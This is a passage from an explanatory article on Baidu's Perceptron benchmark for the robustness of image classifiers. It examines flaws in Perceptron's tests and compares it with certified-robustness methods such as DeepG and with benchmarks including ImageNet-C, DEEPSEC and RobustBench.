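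The two ends of the brightness range also follow different rules. The upper end is the last factor the model passed, but if the model fails during darkening, the lower end is the factor at which it failed. Baidu's examples describe both ends as the smallest change needed to make the model fail, which is true only of the lower end, though the discrepancy is a single tiny step. A larger risk is that Perceptron also fills in a "verifiable" range when the verify option is off. Baidu warns that this range is too wide because the ordinary test takes much larger steps.

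The most serious error is in the spatial test, which combines rotation with horizontal and vertical shifts. In Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.spatial* (2019), the test records the angles that the model passes at each shift and reports the largest. A guarantee that covers every shift needs the smallest of the limits found at each shift. If a model handles rotations of up to 20 degrees on an unshifted picture but only 3 degrees after a four-pixel shift, Perceptron would report 20.

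With its default limits, the spatial test may fail before reaching that point. To find the larger of 0 and −5, the code calls `np.max(0, -5)`, but NumPy treats the −5 as an array dimension, so the call should raise an error. The documentation also specifies angular limits in degrees, but the code treats them as radians, so a user who enters 5 for 5 degrees would get about 286 degrees.

The rotation and brightness guarantees amount to very dense tests of one picture. Past the first critical angle, the rotation test tries about 24,000 angles per degree on a 224-by-224 PyTorch picture. It would miss a failure only if the model failed and recovered between two consecutive, almost identical pictures. This is unlikely but can't be dismissed, since Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the brightness changes that made MobileNet fail. Perceptron's passes are strong evidence of a lower limit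 on the minimum perturbation, but they don't prove one.

### Proofs over a continuous range

Ruling out failures between tested pictures requires limits on how much the pixels can change in between and how the network can respond. Balunović, Baader and colleagues developed DeepG to do this in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), the same year Perceptron appeared. They describe VeriVis's setting as "much more restricted" because it contains only finitely many pictures. DeepG covers every angle in a range, with bilinear interpolation.

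DeepG draws two straight lines for each pixel, one that stays below the pixel's value at every angle and one that stays above it. In the paper's example, the angle $\varphi$ runs from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). DeepG samples the pixel's value at five angles and fits a lower line, $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$, that touches or lies below the samples. The line might still rise above the true value between samples, so DeepG uses a limit on how fast the value can change to calculate the largest possible error, which is 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. It then lowers the line by both amounts to $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$, which never exceeds the pixel's value in that range.

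A separate program, a neural network verifier, then follows these ranges of pixel values through the network's layers. If the correct class keeps the highest score throughout, the model can't fail anywhere in the range. If the verifier can't show this, the model may still be safe, because the lines also allow pictures that no rotation would produce. DeepG can therefore fail to certify a safe model, while Perceptron can make the opposite error and overlook a real failure.

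For handwritten digits, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8 percent of correctly classified pictures against all rotations of up to 30 degrees, using a network with 9,618 neurons. Their largest networks classified small colour photographs. With a network of 312,000 neurons, they certified 91.1 percent for rotations of up to 2 degrees, taking about nine minutes per picture. Another network, with 558,000 neurons, reached 82.2 percent, but it classified only 40.2 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. Their method, DeepG, also certified combinations of rotation with changes in scale, brightness and contrast.

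Later work has mostly tried to make such proofs faster or tighter. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. They also verified the geometric robustness of a self-driving network for the first time. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) note that the verifier gains this speed by accepting looser bounds. Their system, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's slow repeated searches with calculations that suit graphics processors. It is up to 526 times faster, with similar precision, and gives useful results on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs, without special training for rotation or scaling.

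Proofs for full-size ImageNet classifiers are harder. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) tests such classifiers on combined rotation, shifting and scaling, and is closer in scale to Perceptron. Its method, GeoRobust, analyses the network's output directly, using a limit on how fast that output can change. Any guarantee therefore depends on how accurate that limit is.

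Proofs also exist for continuous ranges of brightness. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) treats brightness and contrast together by multiplying each pixel value by one number and adding another. Perceptron's test covers only the multiplication. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used two existing verifiers to test the effect of making every pixel of a medical picture brighter or darker by the same amount, up to 10 levels out of 255. Although the pictures were only 28 by 28 pixels and the networks were very small, 79 of the study's 640 runs ended without an answer. Those 640 runs also included tests that changed each pixel independently.

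Turning a flat picture also fails to reproduce the change in perspective when a camera moves. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended the proofs to camera motion. It builds on *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which replaced DeepG's single straight lines with bounds made of several pieces. For a flat object such as a road sign, a formula gives the position of every point in the new view, and the method bounds each pixel over a whole range of camera positions. The method assumes nothing comes between the camera and the object. If the camera only turns without changing position, the formula also works for scenes that aren't flat.

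Durand and colleagues tested small benchmark networks on 100 pictures from each dataset. For a camera turning sideways by up to 5 degrees, they certified 25 percent of handwritten digits, 7 percent of small colour photographs and none of the traffic signs. They certified no traffic signs for any of the six camera motions, although 178 runs on that dataset timed out. They also tested a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible and had not been trained for robustness. They certified that its answer would stay the same for 16 percent of pictures when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1 percent when it turned by up to one degree.

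## Which models were tested and how Perceptron compares with other benchmarks

Perceptron can test far more models than Baidu published results for. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark lists wrappers for Keras and PyTorch classifiers, three object detectors (YOLOv3, SSD300 and RetinaNet), and cloud services from Baidu and Google. A wrapper lets the software send images to a model and read its output, but a model having one doesn't mean that anyone measured its robustness.

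### The examples and the leaderboard

Baidu's worked examples use seven models:

| Model | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | a different top class |
| ResNet18 | Carlini-Wagner L2; brightness with "verify" on | a different top class |
| VGG11 | salt-and-pepper noise | a different top class |
| VGG16 | blended noise, 100 levels | original label leaves the top ten |
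| Xception | Gaussian noise, 1,000 levels | original label leaves the top ten |
| YOLOv3 | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | no car found |
| Google SafeSearch | contrast reduction, 10 levels | an unsafe picture passes |

Only ResNet18 and ResNet50 have results for the same test and criterion, and even their scores aren't quite comparable, because the ResNet50 script uses the model's own prediction as the correct label, while the ResNet18 script uses the label that comes with the picture. If ResNet18 misclassifies the picture, its distance is zero.

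The Xception example also seems to prepare its image incorrectly. Keras's Xception is designed for pixel values between −1 and 1, but the script uses the scaling for PyTorch's models, which gives values from about −2.1 to 2.6. Any score from this example would partly reflect the unsuitable input.

Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Leaderboard* consists of two plots and a note that more is "Coming Soon". One plot shows the smallest mean squared error at which salt-and-pepper noise fools a model. The other shows the range of rotation angles that Perceptron reports as verified, so it depends on the flawed rotation bound. The text around the plots doesn't include model names, scores or the number of pictures Baidu used. The rotation plot's caption uses "test image" in the singular, so that plot may well be based on one picture.

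### Two pixels in one picture

The most specific result Baidu describes in words is for VGG11. The model misclassified the unaltered example picture, and changing two pixels, or about one in 25,000 for a 224-by-224 picture, was enough to produce a different wrong answer. The mean squared error was at most 0.00004. The test probably succeeded at the first noise level, since that level changes about five pixels on average.

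This result may depend more on the picture than on VGG11. If a model gives two classes almost the same score, nearly any change to the picture can reverse their order. The same model might withstand thousands of altered pixels in a picture it recognises easily.

Testing on a single picture can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A fails at distances of 1, 8 and 9 on three pictures, while model B fails at 3, 4 and 5. On the first picture, B looks three times as robust, although A has the higher average, 6 against 4. This is why Rauber and colleagues define robustness as an average over many pictures. Perceptron's example commands each take one picture, so a user who wants an average has to write a script that repeats the test.

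Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 classifiers on 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each model, they left out any picture it already got wrong, so the set of pictures differed slightly between models. To check whether that mattered, they repeated the comparison on the 327 pictures that all 18 models classified correctly, and found the same trends.

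### Robust to what?

Su and colleagues found that the more accurate models tended to be easier to attack. They fitted a curve to six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness:

$$L_\infty \text{ distance} = 0.062 + 0.029 \,\ln(1 - \text{accuracy})$$

The distance here is the change needed to make the model choose a randomly selected wrong class, with pixel values from 0 to 1. AlexNet, a network from 2012, classified 56.9 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and its distance on the curve is about 0.038. NASNet, from 2017, classified 82.7 percent correctly, but its distance is about 0.011, less than a third of AlexNet's. Less accurate models weren't always more robust, though. One small version of MobileNet was right only 59.1 percent of the time and was still among the easiest models to fool.

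Natural perturbations produce a very different ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a dataset called ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity. The damage includes noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy compression. Nobody searches for the smallest change that fools a model. Every model receives the same damaged pictures, and its score for each kind of damage $c$ is its error rate relative to AlexNet's:

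$$CE_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate at severity $s$. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Three of the networks in Perceptron's examples appear in the results, which include several kinds of damage that Perceptron also tests:

| | AlexNet | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
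| Error on unaltered pictures | 43.5% | 31.0% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 97 | 87 | 80 |
| Impulse noise (coloured salt-and-pepper) | 100 | 100 | 91 | 83 |
| Motion blur | 100 | 93 | 87 | 78 |
| Brightness | 100 | 75 | 69 | 57 |
| Contrast | 100 | 86 | 78 | 71 |
| Average of all 15 kinds | 100 | 93.5 | 84.7 | 76.7 |

AlexNet was the most robust model in Su and colleagues' study but is the worst of these four. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Su and colleagues measured how much an attacker has to change a picture that the model classifies correctly. Hendrycks and Dietterich counted wrong answers on damaged pictures, which also penalises a model for being inaccurate on undamaged ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much the damage raised each model's error rate, again relative to AlexNet, ResNet-50 scored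 105, which made it slightly less robust than AlexNet.

Perceptron's tests for natural perturbations are closer to Hendrycks and Dietterich's second dataset, ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P consists of sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture gradually rotates, brightens or otherwise changes, and the score depends on how often the model's answer changes. Like most of Perceptron's examples, the score measures stability rather than accuracy. When pictures changed in scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6 percent of the time.

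The main difference is that ImageNet-P counts every change of answer across a sequence of altered pictures, while Perceptron looks for the smallest change that causes a failure. Perceptron can locate the breaking point on each picture more precisely than ImageNet-C's five fixed severities can, and it works on any pictures the user chooses. But scores from a private set of pictures can't be compared with other people's, whereas everyone who uses ImageNet-C runs the same test.

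A defence that fails against attackers can also make a model more robust to ordinary image damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already broken. On a version of ImageNet-P with smaller pictures, a ResNet-50's answers still changed 41 percent less often with the defence than without it. Baidu was right to list Perceptron's security and safety tests separately, since a combined score would hide cases like this.

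### When the ranking depends on the attack

Even among attacks, the choice of test can reverse a ranking. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models, most of which had some defence. They used 10,000 small pictures from a dataset called CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. Three of their CIFAR-10 models show how a single minimum-perturbation score can mislead:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Median smallest change, one-step attack | Median smallest change, repeated attack | Accuracy under repeated attack at 0.031 |
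|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 94.1% | 0.037 | 0.008 | 12.2% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.020 | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.017 | 0.016 | 34.3% |

ADP combines several networks and encourages them to make different predictions. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the results. Convex uses training designed to give mathematical guarantees against small changes to the input. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. The repeated attack, BIM, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. All distances are L∞.

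ADP looks almost twice as robust as RSE under the one-step attack but comes last under the repeated attack. The one-step attack missed small changes that would have fooled ADP.

RSE and Convex rank differently depending on the measure, even under the same attack. RSE has the larger median, but Convex gets more pictures right when the attacker may change each value by up to 0.031 (8/255). Convex makes many more mistakes before any attack, which lowers its median, but the pictures it gets right are harder to attack. Which model is better depends on how large a change one expects an attacker to make.

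Dong and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the change. With a minimum perturbation $\rho(x)$ for each picture, this is easy to calculate:

$$\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \text{share of pictures with } \rho(x) > \varepsilon$$

An image that the model misclassifies before any perturbation has $\rho(x) = 0$. The median is the distance at which the curve falls to 50 percent. Perceptron already produces the distances needed for such a curve, so its basic measurement is sound. Problems arise when someone reduces those distances to one number or collects them with only one weak attack.

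They also recommend plotting accuracy against the number of steps or queries the attack uses. Two models may both end up with zero accuracy, but one may get there in 10 steps and the other in 100. Perceptron's search settings affect how thorough each test is, so a useful leaderboard would need to fix and report those settings.

The margin $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner test is one such setting. Su and colleagues tried a margin of 40, which requires the wrong class to win by 40 points of raw score. The attack almost never succeeded against the small MobileNet, although MobileNet had been one of the most vulnerable models when measured by the smallest change that fooled it. Raw scores have different ranges in different networks, so the same margin can be much harder to reach in one than in another. Perceptron's users can run into the same problem if they raise the margin so that the test works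 with a stricter criterion.

Of the models Dong and colleagues tested, those trained on adversarial examples were the most robust. Under the repeated attack at 0.031, one such model, TRADES, classified 56.8 percent of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while an ordinary network classified none correctly.

### Defences that fool the test

A defence can also do well by interfering with the attack, without making the model much harder to fool. This was a problem for *DEEPSEC* (2019), a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Its paper, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. One of its main findings was that combining several defences didn't improve protection overall, though it did improve the worst case.

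In May 2019, eleven days before Perceptron's repository appeared, Carlini (2019), a co-inventor of the Carlini-Wagner attack, called DEEPSEC's results "fundamentally flawed and misleading" in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*. DEEPSEC created its adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested the defended models on them, whereas a real attacker who knew about a defence would attack the defended model directly.

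*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier version of Dong and colleagues' paper, adds that DEEPSEC implemented some methods incorrectly and judged defences by averages. Averaging is a serious mistake in security because an attacker needs only one attack that works. A defence that always stops nine attacks but never stops a tenth still has an average success rate of 90 percent.

Perceptron avoids the first mistake because its Carlini-Wagner test takes gradients from the model under test. But it runs the same attack whatever the defence, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. For example, RSE's median smallest change was 0.293 against NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's scores. That is about 16 times the figure for the repeated attack, probably because RSE's random noise drowned out the small differences in score that NES relies on.

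Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried to prevent such misleading scores in *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard with a library of downloadable models. Its best-known ranking covers CIFAR-10 classifiers under L∞ changes of up to 8/255. The team chose a standard set of strong attacks and excluded models whose gradient with respect to the picture is zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each picture they classify. Such models can defeat a standard attack but remain vulnerable to one tailored to their defence.

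The restrictions make the ranking more trustworthy but exclude some models, including RSE. An excluded defence may be good, but a standard attack can't establish that. Perceptron has no such restrictions. If a model's gradient is zero everywhere, the Carlini-Wagner test has no direction to move the picture in and will probably fail to find an adversarial example. If it does fail, Perceptron reports an infinite distance, which is the best possible score.

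### Detectors and cloud services

These other benchmarks all focus on classifiers, so Perceptron still stands out for supporting detectors and cloud services. Su and colleagues suggested that their findings might also apply to detectors, which often contain the same pretrained classifiers, but they didn't test this.

Cloud services were also worth testing, because a 2017 study by Hosseini and colleagues had fooled Google's Cloud Vision service with impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite this study, and Goodman and colleagues cite it for Perceptron's noise tests. Perceptron made this kind of experiment easy to repeat. However, it doesn't include transfer attacks, which create an adversarial example on one model and try it on another. Su and colleagues tried this on all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 models and found that examples made with VGG networks were especially good at fooling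 the others. An attacker could prepare such pictures on a downloaded VGG network and send them to a cloud service without needing the service's gradient.

### Maintenance and use

Perceptron seems to have attracted little interest. In March 2023, Ecosyste.ms listed the *perceptron-benchmark* repository with 61 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 15 forks (users' own copies). The repository had last been changed on 8 August 2022. AdvBox has attracted much more interest, with 1,393 stars and 265 forks in a later count.

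Parts of the code also no longer run on current versions of Python. Baidu's salt-and-pepper test, which supplies one of the leaderboard's two plots, imports `Iterable` from Python's `collections` module. Python 3.10 removed that shortcut in October 2021, so the import now fails. Baidu may have fixed this line in the repository after publishing this copy of the code. If not, users have to edit the line themselves or install an older version of Python.

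No published study is known to have used Perceptron by name. The best candidate is the 2020 paper by Zhong, Hu and Chen, whose framework resembles Perceptron's. Citations of the AdvBox paper are weak evidence that Perceptron was used, because only one short section of that paper covers it. Goodman and colleagues list four papers that use or cite AdvBox but give no such list for Perceptron. In their appendix, Dong and colleagues name AdvBox, but not Perceptron, among the public platforms they considered. *PRBench* (2025), a newer benchmark concerned with how likely random changes are to make a model fail, also cites the AdvBox paper.

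Ecosyste.ms records a change to RobustBench's code on 21 October 2024, more than two years after the last recorded change to Perceptron's.
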